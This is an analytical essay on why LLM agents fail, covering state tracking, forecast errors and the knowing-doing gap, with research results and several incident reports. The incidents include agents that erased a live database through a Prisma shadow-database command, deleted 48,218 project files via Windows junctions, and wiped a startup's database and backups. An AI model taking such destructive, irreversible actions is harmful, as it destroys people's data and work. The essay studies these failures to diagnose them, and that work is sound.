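Mouseli and Moayedi then gave each history the reasoning the model had written for the other member of the pair. Qwen3-8B tried to move the currently locked file in 39 of the 122 pairs, slightly more than the 37 in which the original reasoning had led it to move the unlocked one. A wrong conclusion in the reasoning was enough to produce a wrong action, even with the correct history still in the prompt. The action seemed to follow the reasoning's overall conclusion or plan. In a related set of pairs without toggles, changing only the explicit statements about the lock, such as "beta.log is locked", almost never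 changed the model's choice to move the file.

### When a correct note goes out of date

An agent's own notes can lead it to act on an outdated belief. Mouseli and Moayedi collected 75 histories for each model in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked. They then told the agent that a background job had toggled the file, which locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move the locked file in 31 of the 75 cases when its notes were in the prompt, and in 10 when the researchers had removed them. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 17 cases with its notes.

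Correct notes were useful. In 75 other cases, the note correctly recorded that a file was locked, and nothing had changed since. Keeping the notes reduced Qwen3-8B's attempts to move the file from 19 to 3, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 10 to 0.

Fresh reasoning helped with outdated notes, but Qwen3-8B still tried to move the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, a job had toggled the same file at least once before, and the model concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. The researchers suspected that the model was confusing the new announcement with an older one, so they labelled each announcement with its position, such as "Event after command 4", and told the model that each was a separate event. In a new comparison, the labels cut the unsafe moves from 26 to 13.

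The labels made existing information easier to interpret. They contained no information about any lock, and the prompt already made the order of events clear, so the improvement is good evidence that some of the mistakes were interpretation errors. An engineer who saw only that the agent had moved a locked file might have added another status check instead of the labels.

### When the correct state is not enough

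Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether losing track of the state was the only problem. In 400 saved decisions per model, they placed a correct table of every file's lock and location just before the command. If losing track were the only problem, the table should have fixed it.

| Added before the command | Qwen3-8B: violations / attempts | Qwen3.5-9B: violations / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 / 43 | 21 / 52 |
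| Correct table of the state | 32 / 101 | 20 / 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 / 52 | 2 / 46 |

With the table, violations fell from 49% to 32% of attempts for Qwen3-8B and from 40% to 16% for Qwen3.5-9B, but the number of violations did not fall because the models attempted far more moves. Qwen3-8B checked files' status only 18 times with the table, instead of 155, and often tried to move files that the table listed as locked. The model's own reasoning worked much better than the table, but meaningless filler of the same length did not, which suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered and not just its length.

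Mouseli and Moayedi conclude that reasoning in this task both updates the model's picture of the locks and connects that picture with the rule about which files the agent may move. The table could replace only the updating.

In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) had more success calculating the state outside the language model. Their module applies the belief-updating rule for POMDPs and gives the model only the resulting probabilities, without the history of actions and observations. They report better results than several alternatives on a classic decision puzzle and a simulated cyberattack. The lock table came at the end of a prompt that still contained the whole history, so older information could still influence the model. But the module needs a complete mathematical description of the environment, which most agents working on real websites or company servers don't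 have.

The lock experiment was limited to two fairly small models from one company in a very simple environment, and the full record of messages and commands always stayed in the prompt. Larger models may track locks more reliably, but agents on long tasks have an added problem because the harness sometimes shortens their history.

### Losing track of the current folder

In an earlier paper, *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 142 failed runs by three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3) on more realistic tasks, such as changing flight bookings, retrieving medical records and managing files. They identified the first part of the task that went wrong in each run and sorted the failures into three groups. In exploration failures, the agent did not gather all the information it needed. In exploitation failures, it had the information but used it wrongly. In the third group,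 it ran out of turns or text allowance.

Exploration failures made up 27% to 30% of the total, depending on the model. Song and colleagues divide them into two types. In the first, the agent does not find the necessary information. For example, the medical records tool returned only part of a patient's history by default, and agents often carried on without realising there was more. In the second, which they call "state awareness failure", the agent loses track of where it is. In the file tasks, agents were sometimes wrong about their working directory, the folder in which their commands take effect.

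Keeping track of the working directory is a simple example of state tracking. An agent that starts in `/home` and runs `cd project`, `cd src` and `cd ..` ends up in `/home/project`, because `cd ..` moves it up one level. If it believes it is still in `src`, it may create or delete files in the wrong place. This is an interpretation error if the agent registered its commands and their results correctly, because they are enough to work out where it is. But Song and colleagues class it as an exploration failure, together with missing patient records that the agent never saw. Their total for exploration failures therefore can't be used to estimate observation errors.

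Losing track of the folder accounted for 23% of GPT-4.1's failures on the file tasks, 29% of GPT-4.1 mini's and about 10% of o3's. These percentages come from small counts, with only three such failures for GPT-4.1. Song and colleagues changed the `cd` command so that its output confirmed the new folder and listed its contents, and those three failures fell to one. They describe the change as turning a reasoning task into a retrieval task, because the agent could now read its location from the latest output. The fix gave the agent a better observation, but the original mistake was not necessarily an observation error.

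Some failures in the exploitation group also involve wrong conclusions about the present. One agent correctly gathered the handling times of a set of customer service cases but miscalculated the average. Others failed to pick out the most expensive item or the earliest arrival. When Song and colleagues gave the model only the figures it needed, it consistently performed the same operations correctly. They attribute the errors to the large amount of irrelevant text in the prompt. A model that passes a short test of a skill may therefore still make interpretation errors when using that skill during a long task.

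### The production database used as a scratch copy

Interpretation errors can be hard to recognise outside the laboratory, as a case from July 2026 shows. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and repair problems on its own. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent wiped all 22 tables on 28 July while working on the database's structure.

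The agent was using Prisma, a tool for changing how a database is organised. Its `prisma migrate diff` command compares two versions of a database's structure and may need a "shadow database", a disposable copy in which it can replay earlier changes. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, Madden (2026) explains that Prisma erases the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent had entered the live database's address in the field for the shadow database.

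*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) gives a fuller account based on the developer's Reddit post. Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from outdated files. Two tables disappeared completely because those files did not mention them. A few minutes later, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then wrote that the database was gone and that it was to blame. The developer could recover much of the content from backups and other sources.

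According to Antipov's headline, the agent confused the live environment with a test environment. If it did, the type of error depends on what the agent had read about the database. The developer had connected it directly to the live database, so it had access to the address, but an address does not necessarily show whether the data behind it matters. If nothing the agent had read identified the database as live, it lacked the necessary information and made an observation error. If it had read a configuration file that clearly labelled the database as live and still concluded that it was a scratch copy, it made an interpretation error.

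In Antipov's account, the agent put the live database's address in the wrong field, and Prisma then treated that database as disposable. The account does not show that the agent mistook the live database for a disposable one. The agent may have known which database it was using but expected a command called "diff" only to compare things, which would be a forecast error. It may also have understood both the database and the command but copied the wrong address.

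People can make the same mistake. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi, a user of the hosting service Railway, reported losing a live database after "mistakenly passing" its address to the same command in the same way. The command and the lost tables look alike in both cases, so we can't tell from them what either operator believed.

The agent's confession doesn't show which mistake it made either. Its alarm suggests that it knew by then that the data was valuable, but it may have learned this only while checking the damage. Madden blames the software instead, calling such losses "tool failures" because one misplaced address can erase a real database. This criticism is fair, though Madden is also promoting a new version of Prisma that doesn't use shadow databases. It explains why the mistake did so much damage, but not whether the agent misread what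 it saw.

Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* reports another case from 2026, in which an agent at the startup PocketOS was supposed to fix a minor problem in a test environment but deleted the company's live database and its backups. The headline quotes the agent's own explanation. If that explanation is accurate, the agent relied on a fact it had not checked, and its mistake would be that it failed to look or that it chose to act despite the uncertainty.

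The most useful evidence in the July case would be the configuration files the agent had opened and what it wrote just before running the command. "I'll use the scratch database" would suggest that it had misidentified the database, while "this only compares the two versions" would suggest a wrong forecast of what the command would do. Antipov quotes only what the agent wrote after the data was gone.

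## Wrong forecasts of what an action will do

An agent makes a forecast error when it understands the current situation but is wrong about what an action will do. The agent that emptied a live database with a "diff" command may have made this error. An agent can be wrong about an action's immediate result, its effects outside the task, or its effects much later.

Forecasts of what a single action will do are the easiest to check, and the most basic is whether the action will work at all. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, an agent that tries to take a mug from a shelf it has already left gets the reply "Nothing happens." If the agent knew where it was but still expected to get the mug, its forecast was wrong, and the mistake is immediately clear from the reply.

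Side effects are changes that the task does not call for. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that opens a window to let out smoke and does not anticipate that the wind will blow loose papers into a spill. The next observation often doesn't show a side effect. On a Linux server, the `rm` command normally prints nothing when it succeeds, whether it has erased scratch files or a company's order records. An agent can therefore correctly predict what it will see next and still be wrong about what its action will do.

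An action's long-run consequences depend on later events, including what other people do. An agent that deletes old logs to free up space may not foresee that an engineer will need them next week to trace a fault. An agent that manages stock may order too little because it underestimates next month's demand. These forecasts are hard to judge, because a bad outcome weeks later may have other causes and even a sensible forecast can turn out wrong.

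An action can have an unexpected result even when the agent was right about the command it wrote, because software between the model and the operating system can change the command before it runs. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) reports a replay of recorded tool calls in which such software altered 1,199 of the 11,982 calls exposed to these changes (10.0%), often without any warning.

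### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, each forecast has the same chance *e* of being wrong, and a single wrong forecast ruins the task. The chance of success is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, the chance of success is 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100.

Most agents observe the result of each action and can sometimes correct their mistakes. If an agent has a chance *e* of making a mistake at each step, and repairs a share *c* of its mistakes before they do any harm, its chance of success over *n* steps is (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ. When *e* is 1%, repairing nine mistakes in ten raises success over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. The lower figure would be about right for an agent that planned all its actions in advance and carried them out without checking the results.

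An agent can repair a mistake only if it notices the mistake while it can still undo it. An agent that overwrites the only copy of a file can't repair the damage, and one that breaks another program without triggering an error message won't know to repair it. Over a long task, the rate of hidden or irreversible mistakes therefore matters more than the overall error rate.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) asked the model DeepSeek V3 to write complete routes through a small grid with two rooms. When the prompt contained the map but no examples, only 16% of the routes stayed inside the grid and avoided walking through walls. Kumar and Cohen looked only at the first illegal move in each route, because the walker's position is undefined after it passes through a wall. Later illegal moves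 may result from the first, so counting them all as separate errors would exaggerate the error rate.

One remedy was to add the correct answers for individual steps to the prompt, such as the moves available from a particular square. With corrections from 60 practice problems, 89% of routes were valid, compared with 40% for the same prompt format without corrections. But each correction also states a fact about the map, so the improvement doesn't show whether the model had misread the map or had read it correctly and expected to pass through walls.

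Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, draw on planning theory for an approximate upper limit on how much an agent loses compared with the best possible one:

loss ≲ 2α ÷ (1 − γ) + β + *C*δ ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and 1 ÷ (1 − γ) is the horizon, or roughly how many steps ahead matter. α is the harm from treating different states as the same, β is the harm from poor planning over the whole run, δ is the one-step forecast error, and *C* is a constant. The forecast term grows with the square of the horizon because the agent can make a wrong forecast at every step, and each one can affect everything that follows. Increasing the horizon from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the forecast term by 100, but the term for confused states by only 10. This is a worst case, which Holt and colleagues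 use to motivate their design, not to predict results.

### Asking a model what happens next

The most direct test of forecasting is to give a model a situation and an action and ask it to predict the result. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this in five text environments. The model received the true record of a run so far and the next action, then had to predict the environment's reply and whether the task was complete. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

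The table gives the percentage of exact matches in four of the environments. SciWorld simulates science experiments, TextWorld is a text adventure and WebShop simulates an online shop. The fine-tuned model had received extra training on tens of thousands of recorded runs from each environment.

| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 |
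| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 |

The general-purpose models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Their low scores also don't all reflect poor forecasting. Giving GPT-5 three examples nearly doubled its score in ALFWorld, probably in part because they showed how the game's replies are worded. In WebShop, the model has to predict search results it can't know. ALFWorld and SciWorld are fairer tests because the model received a full description of the starting state. But it still had to keep track of every change since the start, so a wrong answer could be an interpretation error.

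Matching the real state's exact wording is also a poor measure of whether a prediction is useful. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) proposes checking whether an agent would make the same decision after reading the predicted state as after reading the real one. By that standard, wrongly predicting that a payment went through is worse than getting a colour wrong in a product description, which is usually harmless.

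Li and colleagues also tested whether errors add up. They had agents complete whole tasks using only the fine-tuned Qwen model's predictions, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. Compared with the same agents working directly in the real environment, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often in ALFWorld, 91% in SciWorld, 92% in TextWorld and 67% in WebShop, on average over seven agents. If every inexact prediction had ruined a plan, WebShop's one-step accuracy of 79% would have left only 31% of five-step plans intact. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the inexact predictions were wrong only about details that didn't matter.

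Some cases are much worse than the averages. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini completed every task inside the predicted world, but its actions worked in only 69% of the replays. It succeeded in 97% of tasks when it could see the real results as it acted.

For a coding agent, the closest equivalent is predicting what a program will do. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tests models on 400 cases from Python and C++ programs, without letting them run the code. The best setup predicted the final output correctly in 93.0% of cases with shorter executions and 77.0% of those with longer ones, though the longer cases differed in other ways too. It scored only 65.5% on questions about the program's state inside a loop and 63.5% on questions about its state after one. A model can therefore look better at predicting final outputs than at predicting what happens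 along the way, which is a serious weakness when the program deletes files as it runs.

### Simulating an action before choosing it

Some agents use predictions every time they choose an action. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes two ways they do this. Some simulate several actions and pick the one with the best predicted outcome, while others propose an action first and then use a prediction to check it.

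Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested how much the predictions themselves contribute. They collected 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld, each with four options, one of which would not work. A planning program that had the location of everything picked out the best option or options. Three open models then rated the options, with or without a note beside each one describing what would happen. The table shows how often the models gave their highest rating to a best option.

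| Note beside each option | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| True result, but with newly visible objects left out | 74.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Full true result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| True result with success and failure swapped | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |

The models clearly used the notes, because false ones misled them and true ones helped. The models' own predictions made almost no difference. Llama-8B predicted success for 86% of the actions that would fail. The larger models made this mistake for only about a quarter, but they spotted failures most reliably for actions they would have given the lowest rating anyway.

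More accurate predictions did not help much either. When Chen and Chen told the models to check first whether an action was possible, the share of failing actions that the models expected to work dropped to 32% for Llama-8B, 11% for Qwen-27B and 3% for Gemma-31B. But the models' accuracy in choosing actions stayed within 1.3 points of the result without notes.

The gain from giving models the full true result of each action overstates the effect of their forecast errors. For the two larger models, learning whether and how each action would change the state added about 2.5 points. Learning which objects they would see added more than 5 points on top of that. Those objects were already there, like a mug in a drawer the agent hasn't opened yet, so most of the larger models' gain came from facts about the present that they had not yet observed.

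Over complete tasks, simulation with its own predictions raised Qwen-27B's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, about the same as with true results (88.8%). But when it went to a new place because it predicted the object it needed would be there, it was right only 32% of the time. A note that just repeated what it had last seen in each place raised success to 87.3%. Much of the benefit seems to have come from reminding the agent of relevant information at the right moment, so an agent that does better with simulation is not necessarily good at forecasting.

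Predictions were more useful when they contained new information. Llama-8B chose a best option 5.0 points more often with Qwen-27B's predictions than with no notes, whereas its own predictions had not helped. After each attempt, the agent built by Holt and colleagues records short facts it has learned, such as the position of a hole in the ice, and uses them in later simulations. These facts contributed more to its improvement than any other part of the design.

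A model can also learn to write out predicted states as it plans. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained versions of a 9-billion-parameter model to solve puzzles such as stacking blocks. Some versions learned from sequences of actions alone, while others learned to write the full state after every action. Written states make a faulty plan easier to diagnose, because an investigator can look for the first wrong state.

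But a planner that doesn't write out states may still represent them. Emami and colleagues found that models trained only on valid actions encoded internally which actions were possible, along with some facts about the state. Some models distinguished possible from impossible actions internally even though the probabilities they assigned to possible actions did not reflect this well. Poor predictions therefore don't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

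### Predictions the agent never makes

A model that accurately predicts the effects of actions when asked may not make such predictions before it acts as an agent. Being asked about an action directs the model's attention to the consequences and gives it a chance to work them out. In an ordinary agent loop, the model only has to produce a tool call, so it can choose a familiar command without considering what that command will do in this particular case. Side effects are especially easy to miss because nobody has told the agent which ones to consider.

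An agent may also have a correct prediction available and not use it. Qian and colleagues gave nine models an exact copy of their environment where they could try actions without consequences. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, navigating rooms and moving objects with a robot arm. GPT-5 used the copy in only 21% of runs and GPT-4o in 18%. Llama-4-Maverick used it in more than 99%, but its average success fell from 35% to 27%. Six of the nine models did worse with access to the copy than without it, and requiring models to use it lowered performance further.

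Accurate forecasts helped in Chen and Chen's experiment because the model received one for every option and only had to compare them. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, the agents had to decide what to simulate, understand the result and know when to stop. Many repeatedly replanned without making progress. By the paper's description, each simulated action also used up one of the agent's limited turns, which may account for some of the losses. The study did not include Claude or Gemini models, and newer agents may use simulation better.

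### The 614 junctions

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), the developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, or second copy, of the project on a Windows computer. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. According to the developer's analysis, the script followed the junctions and erased the live project's files, but left the junctions themselves in place.

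The script's log listed 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The script also damaged the project's local version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. Antipov notes that no one independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the accident to the AI's failure to recognise junctions as links. That would be an interpretation error if the agent had seen evidence of what they were. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a French report, instead attributes it to an error in the script, which could not properly recognise certain Windows links. The difference matters because a script can treat a junction as an ordinary folder even if the agent that wrote the script knew better. There are at least four possible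 explanations:

| What the agent believed | Kind of failure | What would support this |
|---|---|---|
| It did not know that the mirror contained junctions | Observation error | Nothing it had read identified them |
| It had seen them labelled as junctions but took them for ordinary copied folders | Interpretation error | A listing with the labels, followed by reasoning that describes them as copies |
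| It knew that they led to the live project but expected the script to leave the files there alone | Forecast error | Reasoning or a code comment that states this expectation |
| It knew that the script might follow them and ran it anyway | Decision failure | A mention of the risk before the script ran |

The script's code would be particularly useful. In Python, for example, the usual test for a symbolic link does not detect junctions. If the script contained this test, the agent may have expected it to protect the live files, which would point to a forecast error. But the agent could also have included the test as routine, without knowing about the junctions. The mirror's history could help too. If the agent had created the junctions earlier in the same session, it had probably seen what they were.

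Neither Antipov nor SC Media UK provides the code or a record of what the agent read and wrote before running it. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the developer's original Reddit post was deleted. The agent told the developer "I broke something" only after the script had finished, so the message does not show what the agent expected. Nobody can tell from this evidence which kind of failure it was. A trial run on another copy might have exposed the fault, but only if that copy's junctions did not also lead to the live files.

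In another case, the command itself provides better evidence. The CyberSec Guru, a security website, reports that Claude Code was supposed to clear an application's cache for The Mythic Society, an organisation in Bengaluru, but wrote a command that tried to delete files across the whole system. The command searched for cache folders and passed each folder's name to a second shell (a program that runs typed commands). The second shell was meant to replace `$1` with that name and delete the folder's contents. But the agent had used the wrong kind of quotation marks, so the first shell replaced `$1` with nothing before the search began, and the deletion started at the top of the file system. The agent had no reason to pass on the folder's name unless it expected `$1` to stand for that name, which is good evidence that it wrongly forecast what the command would delete.

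## Right about the state, wrong in the action

An agent can describe its situation correctly and then act badly on it. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024) reports this gap in the dungeon game NetHack, where OpenAI's GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly called such food very dangerous when asked. That example alone doesn't establish a decision failure, because the model may not have realised that the food it was about to eat was rotten.

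### Pressing the wrong button

Much of the later work builds on a cleaner experiment in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025). It used a "bandit" task, in which an agent chooses among several buttons that give random rewards around unknown averages. The agent has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can, so it has to divide them between the button with the best average so far and others that might be better. A standard rule called UCB scores each button by adding a bonus to its average reward so far, and the bonus shrinks the more often the agent has pressed that button. The agent then presses the button with the highest score.

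The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a Google model, to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. Even then, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58% it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this second figure at 64%.)

This is close to a pure decision failure. The model had just worked out the scores, and the rule turns them directly into an action, so it didn't have to forecast anything. But pressing an untried button also gathers information. Gemma2 27B came close to the UCB rule's performance when it had to try every button once at the start. Its main weakness was stopping exploration too early, much like agents that never list the contents of a shopping cart.

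The size of the gap depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tests whether models call an external tool when a task requires one. It measures the gap as the share of cases in which the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. The gap was 42.6 percentage points for a version of Qwen3-235B that answers directly and 2.0 points for a version that reasons first.

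### Why the reference policy matters

Long tasks are harder to judge than button presses. In *CivBench* (Tudor, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), agents played Civilization VI, a strategy game that can last more than 300 turns, and kept a diary of their plans. Over 23 games, the models carried out between 48.2% and 65.8% of their stated commitments within ten turns, with partly completed ones counting half. Dropping a plan may sometimes have been a mistake, but an agent that postpones a library because an enemy has attacked is behaving sensibly. Tudor and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish the two.

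One solution is to compare the agent with a reference policy, a program that plays the same task well, but the result depends on what data the program can access. In *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents run a simulated supermarket for 180 days. GPT-5.5 finished with a net worth of 24,351, the highest of the seven language models, while the reference policy reached 131,510. The reference policy had privileged access to data inside the simulator, so the gap may reflect both information the agent couldn't get and bad choices.

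Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, give a formula that separates these two parts:

loss compared with knowing the state = loss compared with the best action given the agent's belief + value of knowing the state

Suppose an agent importing goods thinks there is a 70% chance that a port is open. Shipping by sea earns $10 if the port is open and nothing if it is blocked, while shipping by air earns $6 either way. Sea is the better choice because it earns $7 on average. An agent that knew the state of the port would use sea when it was open and air when it was blocked, earning $8.80 on average. Choosing air therefore falls $2.80 short, of which $1 comes from choosing badly and $1.80 from not knowing whether the port is open. An agent that chose sea would still fall $1.80 short, even though it made the best choice given what it knew.

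Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate the agent's belief and found actions that did not fit it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) also used probes and found such actions. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) instead used a reference policy that receives the same reports as the agent.

### Twenty-six weeks of ordering stock

In *STOCKTAKE*, the agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. It starts with 80 units and sells about 20 a week. Each week it reads a report, places an order of any size up to 100 units, and has to explain its decision in writing. Its goal is to minimise the total cost. The main costs are:

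- $4 per unit for shipping through the Suez Canal, which takes three weeks
- $15 per unit for air freight, which arrives the next week, with a limit of 20 units a week
- $1 per week for each unit in the warehouse or in transit
- $20 for each sale missed because the warehouse is empty

Six hidden factors affect these costs: customer demand, the reliability of the cheapest supplier, freight prices, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of the canal. Each one switches at random between normal and troubled conditions. The agent sees only symptoms, such as how many days ships wait to unload, and some of them are misleading. The supplier's scorecard is one grade too high, and for one week a false alarm at the canal looks exactly like a real closure.

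Because the agent's actions never influence the hidden factors, Deb and Krishnan can fix all 26 weeks of events in advance and give every policy the same events. They prepared 50 such scenarios, some with short, separate disruptions and others with long or overlapping ones.

The reference policy applies the belief-updating rule for POMDPs to each of the six factors. It then samples about 200 possible futures from its belief, tests a short list of actions against all of them, and takes the one with the lowest expected cost. Because the sampling is random, Deb and Krishnan use the average cost of 20 runs per scenario.

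They also need a lower point of comparison. For this they use a simple rule that ignores all the symptoms and orders enough each week to bring the total in the warehouse and in transit up to about 93 units. An agent's skill is its position between the two:

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) ÷ (cost of simple rule − cost of reference policy)

A skill of 0 means the agent did no better than the simple rule, and 1 means it matched the reference policy. In one scenario, costs were $9,101 with the simple rule, $6,932 with the reference policy and $8,539 with Claude Sonnet 5. The model's skill was (9,101 − 8,539) ÷ (9,101 − 6,932) = 0.26, meaning it saved about a quarter as much as the reference policy did.

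### Similar diagnoses, different costs

Deb and Krishnan ran four models on all 50 scenarios. A small model, GPT-5-mini, read each week's explanation and listed the factors the agent described as current problems. A disruption counted as detected if the agent named the right factor at any point after the disruption began.

| Model | Disruptions detected | Average delay | Average skill | Scenarios in which it beat the simple rule |
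|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models detected 84% to 88% of the disruptions, usually in the week they began, yet their skill ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. The two models with negative average skill named the problems slightly sooner than the other two. Deb and Krishnan conclude that on this task the models fail mostly in control (what they do about a problem) rather than in state estimation (whether they recognise it).

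Some of the bad responses were too weak. In 87% of the scenarios with a price spike, GPT-5.4 mentioned the high prices but never used its option to fix the current freight price for several weeks. Other responses were too expensive. In one scenario, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly recognised a canal closure that lasted two weeks, but it fixed its freight price for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered another 80 by sea when it already had 117 in transit. Its skill in that scenario was −1.45. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the simple rule in nine scenarios, and in each of them it spent more on air freight than the entire difference between its result and the rule's.

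Deb and Krishnan also report that the warehouse ran short in 24% to 34% of the weeks when the agent had correctly named a problem, depending on which of the four models was used. In scenarios with long congestion at the port, the range was 34% to 43%. These rates don't directly measure the knowing-doing gap. Claude Sonnet 5 ran short in 34% of the troubled weeks it had diagnosed and in only 19% of those it had missed, and the other models showed the same pattern, most likely because severe disruptions are both easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier, before there was anything to diagnose.

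The paper acknowledges other limits. Each model had only one run per scenario, and the benchmark covers one product in one industry with one set of instructions. An agent may know about a problem without mentioning it. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because a second model that graded 100 of the explanations chose exactly the same factors in only 43%, though agreement was 89% on the factors that were really in trouble.

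Another weakness of the detection measure is that it rises when an agent names a real problem but doesn't fall when the agent names one that doesn't exist. An agent that complained about all six factors every week would detect every disruption immediately. It might also waste a lot of money on imaginary problems, which would be interpretation errors. This could explain part of the poor results of Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which named problems quickly but were slow to save money. It is less likely to explain Claude Sonnet 5's results, because about nine in ten of the air orders in its nine bad scenarios coincided with a real disruption.

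### What "control" includes

*STOCKTAKE* divides failures into two kinds, but an agent that knows the present state still has to forecast the results of its options before it can choose well. The reference policy simulates futures and then picks an action, so an agent that diagnoses the state correctly but does worse than the reference policy may have made a bad forecast or a bad choice.

The reference policy also has an advantage in forecasting. Deb and Krishnan gave it the exact probabilities with which each factor changes from week to week, but gave the agents only a description in words. They disclose this and argue that a skill of 1 should count as a demanding standard. The advantage matters more for the diagnosis than for the score. For example, the reference policy has information about how long port congestion tends to last, which an agent needs to decide how much to order.

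Delays make forecasts especially important here. A unit ordered by sea costs money immediately but can't prevent a missed sale for at least three weeks, so an agent that thinks only one or two weeks ahead will count the cost and not the benefit. It can correctly identify that the port is blocked and still order too little. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves more generally that when the important rewards lie just beyond the number of steps an agent looks ahead, its worst-case loss grows in proportion to the length of the task.

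An agent can also name the right problem without knowing the whole state. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) offers a useful test of whether correct answers about the state are enough to blame the decision. The test is whether any single action is right in every situation where those answers would be the same. If there is none, an agent could answer every question correctly and still not have enough information to choose. "The port is in trouble" fails this test because it is true of both a customs hold that will end within a week and congestion that will last for two months, and the right order to place depends on which it is and on how much stock is already on the way.

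### Stock behind a blocked port

The scenario in which Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.26 shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. The port was congested from week 17 to week 24, and demand rose to about 30 units a week from week 20. The agent noticed the growing queue in week 16 and skipped its sea order. By week 22 the warehouse had been empty for two weeks. The agent noted that ships were still waiting 15 days, but counted the 104 units in transit, "arriving weeks 23–25", as four to five weeks of supply. It ordered nothing because it thought more stock would "only add to an already oversized pipeline". The warehouse stayed empty until week 25, when the port cleared and the delayed shipments landed together. Weeks 21 to 24 each cost between $660 and $823.

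Deb and Krishnan treat this as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis, and there is a good case for that. The agent knew that the warehouse was empty, that the port was congested and that every missed sale cost $20. It mentioned the congestion as a reason not to order. It had enough information to see that the 104 units might not arrive soon, and it had another way to get stock.

But the agent's words also fit a forecast error. It knew where the units were but misjudged when they would arrive. The weekly report gives an expected arrival week for each shipment, and the agent probably took its dates from there. Its instructions also said that a congested port holds arrivals for "a week", which could easily suggest a short delay. The agent was also right not to order more by sea in week 22, because a new shipment could not have arrived before week 25, when the 104 units would already be more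 than enough for the remaining two weeks.

Only air freight could have filled the warehouse by week 23. A unit sent by air costs $15 and saves $20 if it prevents a missed sale, so it is worth buying only if the chance of preventing one is above 75%, or slightly less if a leftover unit can replace a later order. An agent that expected deliveries in week 23 was right not to pay for air freight, but its forecast was wrong. If it thought the shipments would almost certainly remain stuck, it should have paid, and the failure was in its decision.

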